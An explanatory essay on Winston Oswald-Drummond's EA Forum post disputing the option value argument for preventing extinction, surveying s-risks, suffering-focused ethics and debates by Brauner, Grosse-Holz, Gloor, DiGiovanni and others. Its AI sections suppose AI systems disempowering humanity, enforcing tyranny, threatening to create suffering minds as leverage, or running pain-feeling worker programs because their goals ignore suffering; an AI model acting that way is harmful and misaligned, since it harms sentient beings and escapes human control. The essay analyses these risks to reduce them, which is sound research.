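# Winston Oswald-Drummond on s-risks and the priority of reducing suffering

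## Who Winston Oswald-Drummond is and what s-risks are

Winston Oswald-Drummond is a writer in the effective altruism community, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In 2021 he joined the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small research organisation, to work on operations and outreach. He argues that people who care about the long-term future should put some of their effort into preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, because preventing human extinction would not by itself prevent such suffering. Oswald-Drummond thinks the inhabitants of the very worst futures would probably lack the power or the will to improve them, contrary to the common reply that survivors could fix a bad future later. He is concerned with how good the future will be if humanity survives, and does not want extinction to become more likely.

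### His public record

The argument appears in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a six-minute read posted on 24 October 2023 to the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site. The account displays only the name "Winston", and the post gives no surname or employer. Oswald-Drummond is probably the author, but this is an inference from the first name, the subject and the small number of people who write about it.

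By April 2026 the post had 138 points (the forum's tally of reader votes) and seven comments, according to the list of posts under the EA Forum's *S-risk* entry. That is a good score for the subject. A beginner's guide by the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, which appeared on the forum a week earlier and which the post quotes, had 130. Other writers later linked to the post, for instance in a March 2024 reading list on the "long reflection" (a proposed period in which humanity settles moral questions before taking irreversible steps) and in the announcement of a debate week the forum held in March 2025. Points and links are a rough measure of interest, but they don't show how many readers changed their minds.

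The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) hired him in 2021 along with the researcher Teo Ajantaival, according to its *2021 year in review and our plans for 2022* (2022). CRS was a tiny organisation funded by individual donations, and it spent about £81,500 that year, nearly all of it on salaries. Its *Year in Review 2022* (2023) lists him as one of five team members, with the role "Research Operations/Outreach"; the other four were researchers, writers or advisers. His name is missing from the list in CRS's *Year in Review 2023* (2023), published that December, and from the team pages that CRS had online in November 2025 and, under the title *Team*, in July 2026. CRS gives no reason or leaving date in any of these, so it is unclear whether he still worked there when the October 2023 post appeared.

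On 19 June 2023, Effective Thesis, a group that coaches people on choosing research questions, published *Preventing S-risks*, an introduction to the field, and thanked DiGiovanni and Oswald-Drummond for feedback. The introduction's views belong to Effective Thesis, since the two are credited only with feedback. The recordings on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Video & Audio Content* page feature its two founders, and no readable record of a talk by Oswald-Drummond has turned up.

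Those founders are Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, who set up CRS in 2020, according to its EA Forum entry (2020). Baumann is a former quantitative trader who has done research on cooperative AI, and Vinding is a mathematics graduate who has written several books on ethics. Their organisation's stated mission is to find out how limited resources can relieve as much suffering as possible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page argues that suffering matters equally whenever it happens and whoever undergoes it, including wild animals, invertebrates and any artificial beings that turn out to be sentient, meaning able to feel. CRS expects the vast majority of sentient beings to live in the long-term future, so it concentrates on suffering there, and above all on avoiding outcomes with astronomical amounts of it. In late 2026 it was raising money to hire researchers in AI or space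 governance, as its *Essay contest* page shows.

### The terms

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth. Today's factory farms cause suffering to enormous numbers of animals, but not on that scale. An s-risk does not have to be likely, and many people who work on s-risks consider them improbable but bad enough to deserve attention anyway.

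The definition concerns the amount of suffering, regardless of how much happiness there is. A future could contain an astronomical amount of suffering and even more happiness. People who agree on every fact about such a future can still disagree about whether it would be worth having, because that is a moral question.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. The online textbook chapter *Suffering-focused Ethics* groups several older doctrines with it, including negative utilitarianism and prioritarianism. On the strictest form of negative utilitarianism, we should minimise suffering, and happiness has no weight of its own. On prioritarianism, a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Views in the family differ widely. A prioritarian can think that creating happy lives is good, while Simon Knutsson, who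 writes for CRS part-time, holds that nothing has positive value. Oswald-Drummond's post does not commit him to any theory in the family. A person can worry about s-risks without holding one, since vast suffering is very bad on almost every moral view. The theories differ over how much good it would take to make up for it, if any amount could.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It rests largely on how many people could live in the future. If civilisation lasts for millions of years or spreads to other planets, nearly everyone who ever lives will live later than we do. Longtermists have often concluded that the first task is to keep humanity going. But an enormous future could also contain an enormous amount of suffering, so longtermists also have to consider how much of it could go badly.

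An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as under a worldwide tyranny that can never fall. In the first version of the October 2023 post, Oswald-Drummond used "existential risk" to mean extinction together with undesirable lock-ins (bad arrangements that have become impossible to change) that fall short of an s-risk. A commenter objected to grouping the two, arguing that preventing extinction makes matters worse if the future will contain more bad than good, whereas preventing a bad lock-in seems to be an improvement whatever the future holds. Oswald-Drummond conceded that he had been writing about extinction and said he would edit the text, but added that a bad lock-in can still prevent something even worse.

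An s-risk can come about with humanity alive and well. Suppose people settle ten thousand planets over the coming millennia. They are prosperous, peaceful and free, but they still eat animals, and each planet has as much animal farming as Earth has today. The animals' suffering each year is then ten thousand times what it is now, and it continues for as long as the settlements do. A policy aimed only at human survival would have fully succeeded. The settlers might even see their history as the fulfilment of human potential, in which case many of them would deny that any existential catastrophe had taken place.

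The example is invented, but Effective Thesis point to real precedents for the attitudes in it. History has many cases of deliberate cruelty and even more of indifference to the welfare of some group of people or animals, and in factory farming new technology made an old harm far larger. These precedents are decent evidence that progress alone does not remove suffering. They are weaker evidence about scale, because nothing in history comes near the quantities that "astronomical" implies. According to the EA Forum entry, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022. This meant that s-risks might rank among the top global problems if people examined them more thoroughly.

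### How advanced AI could lead to s-risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk, another organisation in the field, shared DiGiovanni's guide on the forum on 17 October 2023. The guide divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a by-product of pursuing a large-scale goal. The farms on ten thousand planets are an example, because the settlers raise the animals for meat, not to make them suffer. In agential s-risks, somebody inflicts suffering on purpose, whether out of malevolence or as a weapon in a conflict. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no one started and no one intervenes to stop.

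AI matters to s-risks because it could let whoever controls it, or the AI system itself, act on a larger scale than anyone has before, and because it could create new beings that suffer. An incidental s-risk could involve both.

Suppose a very capable AI system has the job of producing as much of something as it can, perhaps scientific results, and has gained control of a great deal of computing power. It divides the work among billions of smaller programs. It can build these to either of two designs. The first has no inner life. The second learns through something like pain, which drives it away from its mistakes, and it does the same work for 1% less. We can write what the system is trying to maximise as

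output − *w* × suffering,

where *w* is the weight it gives to suffering. A humane planner has a *w* well above zero and pays the extra 1%. If the people who built the system never thought about the welfare of programs, *w* is zero. The second term vanishes, and the system picks the painful design. It would do the same if the saving were a thousandth of a percent. Then it makes as many copies as its hardware will hold.

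No one in this story is cruel. The story assumes that the programs suffer, which is uncertain. We don't know whether software can suffer, and even if it can, the most efficient design might not. Effective Thesis treats sentient AI only as a possibility, but adds that digital minds could come to outnumber biological ones because they may be more efficient and quicker to replicate. If software can never feel anything, this scenario would not be an s-risk, though an AI that overlooked suffering in the same way could still run the farms.

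In comments on the forum, Winston rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice what was wrong with its goal and correct it. He wrote that intelligent agents could have more or less any values, and that an AI might understand that its values clashed with ours and not care. He thought this would hold even if moral realism were true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, because a system could work out those facts and remain unmoved. He referred to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it removes a reason to assume that a clever AI will be kind but leaves open which goals developers will produce.

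Alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values, would be the obvious remedy if it fully succeeded. The worry is a near miss, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but differ in a way that causes great suffering.

Better alignment may not always mean less suffering, even if perfect alignment would leave very little. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips might well kill everyone, but it would have no particular use for creatures like us and would fill space with metal. A second system might value the existence of living, conscious people, but not whether their lives go well. It would have a reason to create huge numbers of people and keep them alive, but no reason to use resources to make their lives bearable. Its values would be closer to ours than the first system's, but the result would be much worse. Brian Tomasik, an adviser to CRS, wrote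 about this danger in his essay *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, which is on Effective Thesis's reading list.

The comparison may not hold, because the paperclip maker might also run its factories with worker programs that feel pain, and then missing by a wide margin would not prevent suffering. People can currently only guess how likely a near miss is compared with clean success or total failure.

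Agential s-risks require someone who intends harm, and the simplest case is control by a malevolent ruler. A tyrant today depends on soldiers who are willing to shoot and officials who carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or join a plot. The tyrant also grows old, and the successor may be milder. If AI systems did the policing, fighting and administration, and obeyed one person, refusal and plotting would no longer be a threat. If the ruler could also live indefinitely, or build AI systems that continued the same policies, death would no longer be a limit either. Effective Thesis warns that technology could consolidate power indefinitely in this way, and that leaders high in sadism or psychopathy would find it much easier to stay in office. The danger becomes astronomical if such a regime spreads through space or rules over digital minds that it can copy and punish at will. History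 has had many malevolent rulers, but the rest of the argument depends on AI good enough to replace nearly everyone a ruler needs.

Conflict can also cause vast suffering without any sadism. Two powerful AI systems might want the same resources, and one of them might care about sentient beings. The other could threaten to create a vast number of suffering minds unless its rival gives way. The threat works only because the rival is compassionate. If the rival refuses, perhaps to avoid inviting more threats, the threatening system must either carry out the threat or lose credibility. If it carries out the threat, it causes the suffering deliberately, though it takes no pleasure in it. Human hostage-takers reason in much the same way, although AI systems might be better than people at reaching a deal before a threat is carried out.

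Natural s-risks have the loosest connection with AI. Wild animals suffer from hunger, parasites and predators without anyone causing it. Wild animal suffering on one planet is too small in scale to count as an s-risk, but similar life might exist on a great many planets. A civilisation with advanced AI could perhaps reduce this suffering, but it would continue if neither the civilisation's people nor its machines had goals that included the welfare of wild animals.

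## The option value argument and his objection to it

### The case for keeping the choice open

Someone who doubts that humanity's future will be good may also doubt that preventing extinction is worth much effort. According to the option value argument, we should prevent extinction even so, because survivors can later decide, with more knowledge, whether civilisation should continue or expand. Economists use "option value" to mean the value of keeping a choice open. For example, a family that rents a house for a year before buying it pays extra, but can find problems such as damp before committing to the purchase.

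Extinction could never be undone if it turned out to be a mistake. Our descendants will probably understand the universe and ethics better than we do, and if they conclude that civilisation does more harm than good, they can still end it or keep it small. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) wrote in *Normative uncertainty* that if humanity continues to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future". He added that a large reduction in population might be more realistic.

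A pessimist who is 70% sure that the future will be bad should still want humanity to survive, as long as our descendants will find out which kind of future they are in and will end it if it is bad. Survival then gives a 30% chance of something wonderful and a 70% chance of a future that ends before it does much harm.

Another version of the argument, which DiGiovanni attributes to MacAskill in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, is based on moral uncertainty. It holds that even someone whose best guess today is that reducing s-risks matters most should not act fully on that guess, but should help humanity survive long enough to think properly about ethics. This would be second-best for a while, but people might then discover priorities that we would otherwise have missed.

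*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, a master's thesis in philosophy by Rozendal (2019), describes a thought experiment in which you have one hour to press a button that would permanently end all sentient life. You don't press it, because you expect future people to create more happiness than suffering. Thirty years later, scientists prove that suffering takes far less energy to create than happiness, and your decision looks terrible. If the button had remained available, you could have waited for the proof before deciding. According to the option value argument, a surviving civilisation always has such a button. Oswald-Drummond objects that in the worst futures, nobody who wanted to press it would be able to.

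### The objection

In *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Oswald-Drummond accepts that extinction is irreversible and disputes that survivors could stop. His reasoning comes to this (the numbering is not his):

1. To use the option, the inhabitants of a bad future need control over what happens, the ability to coordinate, and enough impartial concern for others to want to stop.
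2. The futures with the most severe s-risks lack at least some of these.
3. So the option is missing in the futures where it would prevent the most suffering.
4. So we cannot rely on future people to avoid s-risks by default, and preventing extinction is not enough to prevent s-risks.

He concludes that some resources should go to preventing the worst cases in advance. He also says outright that we should not consider increasing extinction risk, and should instead work to make the future better if humanity survives.

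The second premise is easiest to see when the victims are not the decision-makers. Animals farmed on ten thousand planets have no say in whether the farms close, and the settlers who do have a say want to keep eating meat. A tyrant with an army of obedient machines could stop the suffering without anyone's agreement, but does not want to. An AI system that gives suffering no weight would not treat it as a problem.

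Oswald-Drummond wrote only a few paragraphs of argument himself and then quoted three earlier texts at length. The phrase in his title comes nearly word for word from the first, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* by Brauner and Grosse-Holz. They asked what it would take for future people to decide against colonising space on moral grounds. Those people would have to resist strong economic incentives and coordinate so well that not a single group set off. A little progress wouldn't help, because they would have to pass a threshold in values, understanding, unselfishness and coordination alike. People good enough to pass it would probably colonise space fairly humanely anyway.

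Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers. They assume that ideal reflection is equally likely to lead us to a moral view focused on preventing bad things or to a balanced one, and that indifferent and good actors are equally likely to control the future. On the focused view, colonising space is worth −100 under indifferent actors and −10 under good ones. On the balanced view, it is worth −5 and +100. Good actors who came to hold the focused view would choose not to colonise space, so the −10 becomes 0, but indifferent actors would colonise it anyway, so the −100 remains. Averaged over the four cases, the option not to colonise adds only 2.5. In a fuller model, where they were 90% confident that the future's value lay between −0.9 and 0.9, they estimate the option's value at 0.07. They still favour preventing extinction for other reasons, so one can accept Oswald-Drummond's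 objection and still work to prevent extinction.

Oswald-Drummond took a point about strategy from Lukas Gloor, who also commented on a draft. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor addressed people unsure whether to accept a downside-focused view, which holds that preventing very bad futures matters more than securing very good ones. If they leave the question to later generations, those generations will act on the downside-focused answer only if careful and open-minded altruists end up in charge. But in that case, most bad futures would already have been averted. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people have control.

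Gloor thought option value raised the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not enough to make this a top priority for someone with only a small credence in views that stress the upside. In his view, some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and surviving altruists could work on it. Our descendants might also learn something that changes the whole picture, for example that failing to act would allow more suffering than acting would cause. And if many people came to value the upside after careful thought, that would suggest the future held more of what they valued. Oswald-Drummond quoted this passage but didn't discuss it.

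The passage from DiGiovanni describes two ways humans could lose control. If people settle other star systems before reflecting together, the distances could make it very hard for the settlements to coordinate on anything. And if AI systems permanently disempower humans, the survivors will have no option to use, however wise they are.

Rozendal had made much the same case four years before the post, and linked to his thesis in the comments. He sorted futures by whether people are able to change course and whether they are motivated to. The option has value only if they are both able and motivated, and a future with such people is unlikely to be bad. In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt he prepared for the forum but never posted, Rozendal said he had learned the arguments from people at the Effective Altruism Foundation, so the objection was circulating well before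 2023.

### What the option is worth in numbers

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Extinction is worth 0. If humanity survives, it has three possible futures, with the probabilities and values below. If humanity can stop a bad future, that future is worth 0 instead of its negative value.

| Future, given survival | Probability | No future can stop | Every bad future can stop | Only the reflective one can stop |
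|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bad but reflective | 10% | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad and uncontrolled | 30% | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| **Expected value** | | **25** | **60** | **30** |

If the option to stop were available in every bad future, it would add 35 to the value of survival. If it is available only in the reflective one, it adds 5, so someone who assumes 35 overestimates its value sevenfold.

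Now suppose that we could instead improve the future by moving five percentage points of probability from the uncontrolled future to the good one. Each point replaces a 1% chance of losing 100 with a 1% chance of gaining 100, which adds 2 to the expected value of survival. Five points therefore add 10, twice what the usable option is worth. The example leaves out how hard such a shift would be to achieve.

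If the uncontrolled future is worse, at −300, the usable option is still worth 5, because it never applied to that future. But survival now has an expected value of −30. The expected value becomes negative when the uncontrolled future falls below −200. Someone who accepted these numbers and considered nothing else would have to regard extinction as the better outcome.

### Why he can still oppose extinction

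Oswald-Drummond denies that we should consider increasing extinction risk, but this does not follow from his objection to the option value argument. If anything, the objection removes a reason for pessimists to favour survival. His post gives no separate argument for the denial, but suffering-focused writers have offered several elsewhere.

One consideration is moral uncertainty. A person might think that −300 is the right figure on one plausible moral view and −100 on another. If they are equally confident in both, the expected value of survival in the example is zero, which removes the case for extinction. Another consideration is cooperation. Almost everyone wants humanity to continue, and people who want to reduce suffering need their help. Working against something that others care about so much would be a gross breach of cooperation, would disgrace the cause of reducing suffering, and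 would be wrong under common-sense morality.

Attempts to raise extinction risk could also produce catastrophes that people survive. Rozendal reports that most scholars who have looked at the question think a small group of survivors could rebuild civilisation, perhaps under worse conditions than ours. A brutal, damaged society that later recovered its technology would do little to prevent s-risks.

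Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the value of extinction may not be zero. If humanity disappears, extraterrestrials, a later species on Earth or an AI that humans built might colonise space instead, and they might care less about suffering than we do. Extinction would then have negative value, which would make survival look better by comparison.

I find these reasons persuasive in combination, although they are mostly about what acting on such a conclusion would involve.

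 They leave open how a convinced pessimist should feel about extinction, but they give even that person strong grounds not to promote it.

### Bad futures that begin as mistakes

To defend his second premise, Oswald-Drummond asks "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" if their inhabitants could reflect and coordinate. This comes close to making the premise true by definition. If a future counts as one of the worst only when nobody in it can put things right, we learn nothing from the premise about how likely such futures are. The premise has content only as a forecast that most of the suffering we should expect lies in futures under indifferent, malicious or uncontrolled powers. Gloor makes this forecast, as do Brauner and Grosse-Holz. It is plausible, but it rests on judgement because nobody has data on it.

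Some terrible futures could come from honest error. For example, a kind and well-organised civilisation might run trillions of programs that are in pain because its scientists are sure that software cannot feel. After two centuries someone discovers the mistake, and the civilisation redesigns the programs within a year. It had control, coordination and concern for others all along, and lacked only the knowledge that proponents of the option value argument expect our descendants to gain.

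The case counts against a sweeping version of the objection, but it gives little support to the value of being able to choose extinction, because the civilisation fixes its programs and carries on. Rozendal allows for "fringe cases" in which wise and powerful people would have good reason to choose extinction, but only if they had no other way to improve their future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise exclude ordinary learning and correction from option value, because they have already counted them in their estimate of how good the future will be.

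A defender of option value can reply that the label hardly matters. If survivors can correct mistakes, that is a reason to want survivors, and the reason is stronger the more bad futures are correctable. In the worked example, if a third of the uncontrolled futures turned out to be correctable and the other two thirds did not, the option would be worth 15 instead of 5.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out in a footnote that option value depends on what a person is unsure about. Letting future people decide has a lot of option value if you trust them but don't know which moral view is right, and none if you doubt that they will be altruistic at all. Oswald-Drummond has the second kind of doubt. He doesn't expect people to reflect carefully and do the best thing even in futures that go fairly well, though he says his objection doesn't depend on this.

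### Whether a long reflection would help

Humanity could try to secure the conditions the option needs in advance, by holding a long reflection after it has made itself safe and before it settles space. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals for its length that range from Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years. If it worked, people would have the knowledge and control to use the option before it was too late.

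Hanson, an economist, thinks the idea is spectacularly bad. In a passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small local choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also raises the worry that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress, which would defeat the purpose.

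A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post had similar doubts, arguing that humanity will probably follow its immediate interests and that even a real long reflection could end in deep disagreement or fall into the hands of malevolent people. The commenter added that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control and bringing about a worst-case future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that options in general can do harm when the people who inherit them have worse values or judgement. But they think the specific option of not colonising space is very unlikely to do harm, because people who held back for altruistic reasons would rarely do so when we would have wanted them to go ahead.

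Another commenter went further than Oswald-Drummond, arguing that even reflective humans might choose terrible things because many people have values the commenter finds horrifying. They might accept enormous s-risks in return for enormous benefits, insist on harsh retribution, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. The commenter compared them to paperclip-making AIs that pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. In the worked example, this would remove even the 5 points that the option was worth, because people in the bad but reflective future would consider that future carefully and decide to keep it. Whether they would be wrong is a moral question, and anyone who shares their values will find the prospect much less alarming.

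### What the objection leaves standing

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, objected to the post's title because readers might take it to mean that increasing option value never works, when Oswald-Drummond had argued only against one use of the idea. Dai suggested "The option value argument for preventing extinction doesn't work", but the title has stayed the same.

Dai has a point, because some work on s-risks itself creates options. One approach in DiGiovanni's guide is to put future generations in a better position to use what they learn about impending s-risks. This approach makes sense only if some of them will have the power and the will to act, and it is meant to make that more likely.

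In the exchange about "existential risk", Oswald-Drummond explained that he had included bad lock-ins to answer a variant of the option value argument, according to which we should prevent lock-ins in the near term so that future people can coordinate against s-risks. He thought this might be a weird argument to make, and the text now refers only to extinction. But the variant is harder to answer than the original, because preventing a lock-in can preserve some of the control and coordination that his first premise requires, while preventing extinction ensures only that someone will exist.

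## How much effort should go to preventing suffering, and what work on AI it would fund

Oswald-Drummond concludes only that some resources should go to preventing the worst futures. Someone could agree with his whole post and still think s-risks should get only 1% of the money that longtermists spend. The claim that s-risks should come first needs more premises. Baumann (2020), the co-founder of CRS, names three in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*: longtermism, a suffering focus (avoiding severe suffering has priority over goals such as a flourishing future) and a worst-case focus (the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent the particularly bad outcomes).

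People can hold each premise more or less strongly. Against longtermism, Baumann notes that later decisions will probably undo most of what we do now, that a vast number of future people will share in shaping the outcome, and that they may be better placed than we are to solve their problems. The last point is closely related to the option value argument. Oswald-Drummond's objection to that argument applies here too, because people in the worst futures might know more than we do and still be unable to act, but it doesn't address the other two points. Baumann replies that altruists can invest their money until better opportunities come up, or aim to improve civilisation one or two centuries from now.

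To support the worst-case focus, Baumann compares a future with no severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with an astronomical amount. To illustrate the reasoning, I assign them 0, 1 and 1,000,000 units of suffering, and give the second a probability of 50% and the third 0.01%. The second then contributes 0.5 to expected suffering and the third contributes 100. Lowering the third's probability from 0.01% to 0.0099% would therefore do more good than ruling out the second entirely. Nobody can measure the real figures, however. Baumann warns that there is a fine line between taking expected values seriously and letting tiny chances of enormous stakes override everything else. He endorses moderate versions of all three premises, and considers work on s-risks valuable but "not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

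### Whether the future will be good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a future where humanity colonises space would be good on most moral views that count welfare. They argue that future people will have powerful tools for getting what they want. Many will want things we would also value on reflection, or things we are neutral about, but very few will want exactly what we consider bad. Most deliberate effort should therefore do good, and most harm should be a side effect. Evolution may have given many animals more pain than pleasure, but digital minds need not have the same imbalance. Even slight concern for these minds might lead their makers to give them pleasant lives.

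They also modelled a civilisation like ours spreading through space with its farmed and wild animals. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth of a person on the first method and a hundredth on the second. Small wild animals are extremely numerous and may suffer more than they enjoy, so the choice of method determines whether the result is positive or negative, and no experiment can currently show which method is right.

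DiGiovanni disagrees with them, though he accepts that preventing extinction is probably good for a utilitarian who doesn't give suffering much more weight than happiness. He points out that anyone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. Artificial minds may get even less sympathy than animals. He adds that many longtermists think a really good future needs many things together, such as knowledge, freedom and real relationships. A future that lacks some of them might be worth little, whereas intense pain is terrible by itself. Imperfect futures could therefore contain much that is bad and little that is good, even if hardly anyone wanted that.

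He also gives an exact condition for when the argument that others might colonise space if we don't would favour human survival. Let *p* be the probability that others colonise space after human extinction, and let their colonisation be *x* times as bad as ours. If ours has a value of −1, extinction has an expected value of −*px*, so survival is better only if *x* > 1/*p*. If *p* is 20%, their colonisation must be more than five times as bad as ours. We know of only one technological species, so any estimate of *x* is a guess.

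Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Their estimate assumes future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, and in that case the expected suffering our descendants create exceeds what they relieve. Factory farming is firmer evidence than any of these estimates, but it is a single case from one planet. Oswald-Drummond doesn't need to settle the matter, because even a future that is good on average can include a serious risk of something terrible.

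### How much suffering weighs against happiness

Part of the dispute is moral, and a simple formula separates two questions that people often run together. Let the value of a future be

*H* − *kS*,

where *H* is the amount of happiness, *S* the amount of suffering and *k* the weight of suffering relative to happiness. Take a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. It is worth having if *k* is below 100. Now suppose a donor can either prevent one unit of suffering or create 20 units of happiness. The donor should prevent the suffering if *k* is above 20. Someone who sets *k* at 50 should therefore be glad that this future will exist and still spend the money on reducing suffering. Baumann prefers to ask what extra resources could achieve, because asking how much happiness and suffering the future contains makes people think of extinction as the default thing to work on.

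In their introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding give preventing severe suffering priority over creating happiness. They observe that relieving someone who is starving is urgent, while it seems fine not to give more pleasure to a person whose life has no problems. They argue that failing to prevent severe suffering leaves a victim, whereas nobody is worse off because a happy person was never born. They also take seriously the judgement of victims who find their suffering unbearable and say that no good elsewhere could make up for it. Both writers also doubt that anything has positive value in itself, but they say their case does not depend on this.

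The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects to negative utilitarianism, the strictest version of such a view. He imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating a world with billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. Negative utilitarianism favours creating nothing, which Hurka calls "absurd". Knutsson and Vinding reply that rival theories have worse implications. A utilitarian who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering would have to approve of killing everyone painfully if this made room for enough happier beings. They also doubt that choices between imaginary worlds are a good guide to real priorities.

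Hurka's example is a convincing objection to the view that any pain outweighs any happiness, but Knutsson and Vinding are mainly concerned with severe suffering. If we replace the toothache with years of torture, far fewer people will call the refusal absurd. Hurka himself thinks that a world of intense pain would be much worse than a world of intense but mindless pleasure would be good.

A finite *k* also leads to a problem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the very repugnant conclusion. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, a world with a huge population in torment can be better than a paradise, provided it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Raising *k* from 1 to 1,000 only means that a thousand times as many of these people are needed. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that happiness can outweigh mild suffering but never the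 most severe. Defenders of this view have to explain why a slight increase in pain at the boundary makes suffering impossible to outweigh.

Facts about pain and pleasure help only a little. Intense pain is easier to produce in humans than intense joy. Evolution may explain this, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes by being killed, but can't gain as much in that time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses this explanation to suggest that other beings could have joys as great as their miseries. That weakens any argument from human experience to a high *k* for digital minds. But it doesn't answer Knutsson and Vinding's point about victims, which would stand even if the best joys were as intense as the worst pains.

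### Whether anyone can reduce s-risks now

Even people who care most about suffering may doubt that they can do much about the distant future. During the EA Forum's *existential choices debate week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users voted on whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. "We" meant intelligent life originating on Earth, so a civilisation of flourishing AI systems counted as survival even if all humans had died.

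Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, included Oswald-Drummond's post in the reading list and summarized it as arguing for "at least some effort" on better futures. He first put the post on the wrong side, then counted it as a vote for improving the future after a reader pointed out the mistake. Even the corrected label goes somewhat beyond the post, because someone who thinks better futures deserve some effort could still want the next donation to go to preventing extinction.

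In the *Discussion Thread*, several voters thought that improving the future mattered more but was harder to do. One had joined the community mainly because of work connected with CRS, and thought that preventing extinction could well do more harm than good. Even this voter, who had reason to hope the work would succeed, was very unsure whether anyone could improve long-term outcomes, and mentioned recent posts by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

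The philosopher Andreas Mogensen said at the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) that part of the difficulty is that extinction is permanent, while the effects of changing people's values or institutions may fade over time. MacAskill replied that some arrangements could become permanent this century, because AI systems could enforce them indefinitely or because whoever settles a star system first could defend it against much stronger attackers. He thought such lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

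MacAskill also said that a decade earlier it had seemed nearly impossible to do anything about AI takeover or engineered pathogens, and that he had been sceptical himself. Research and new organisations then created dozens of places to work or donate. This is a reason to fund exploratory research on neglected problems, but judging by the fields that took off leaves out those that didn't. It is also harder to show that people reduced the risk than that they found things to do.

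*Beyond Existential Risk* developed the case for improving the future. Its target is Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

*P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means we do nothing special, and 1 means we take the action. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable by restricting freedom and diversity. If *K*₀ is 1, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second is a loss of 0.05. Under maxipok, we should choose the world government, even though the net effect is a loss of 0.04.

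The paper recommends more work on the values, institutions and distribution of power that might be locked in. It suggests spreading power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, postponing claims to resources in space, and writing major treaties so that states must renew them. Early events could matter a great deal, because a dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to gain another twenty, and then obtain AI systems that make the regime permanent.

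Oswald-Drummond would presumably welcome much of this, since he also thinks survival alone is not enough and that the outcome depends on who has control. But the paper gives as much weight to missing out on a wonderful future as to ending up in a terrible one. Under its formula, if a good future has a 60% chance of happening, raising its value from 100 to 110 adds 6 to expected value. Removing a 2% chance of a future worth −300 adds the same amount, but only this second change reduces an s-risk. The paper is also more optimistic than Oswald-Drummond about moral reflection before a lock-in.

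### What work on AI could prevent

In his post, Oswald-Drummond does not propose a programme of AI research or say how much money one should get. DiGiovanni's guide, which he quotes, is more specific, with targeted options that include designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict or near misses, and improving coordination and security among AI labs.

The way AI systems are trained could cause some conflict. If developers reward a system for its own score minus its rival's, it gains 4 points by giving up 1 point to make the rival lose 5. Rewarding it only for its own score removes that incentive. Threats are harder to deal with, because a system that cares about sentient beings gives its rivals something to threaten. One proposal is to give the system a surrogate goal by making it care just as much about something worthless, such as a particular metal sphere. A rival could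 then threaten the sphere, and if negotiations failed, only the sphere would be lost. This works only if rivals believe that the system cares about the sphere and find the sphere at least as convenient to threaten as real victims. The system must also not give in more readily than before, or it will attract more threats.

Coordination among labs could give developers time to find dangerous flaws. A lab with a three-month lead that spends six months checking its system will fall behind unless its competitors agree to wait too. Better security would make it harder for a malevolent ruler to steal a system that could replace soldiers and police, but it would not protect against a ruler who already controls the lab.

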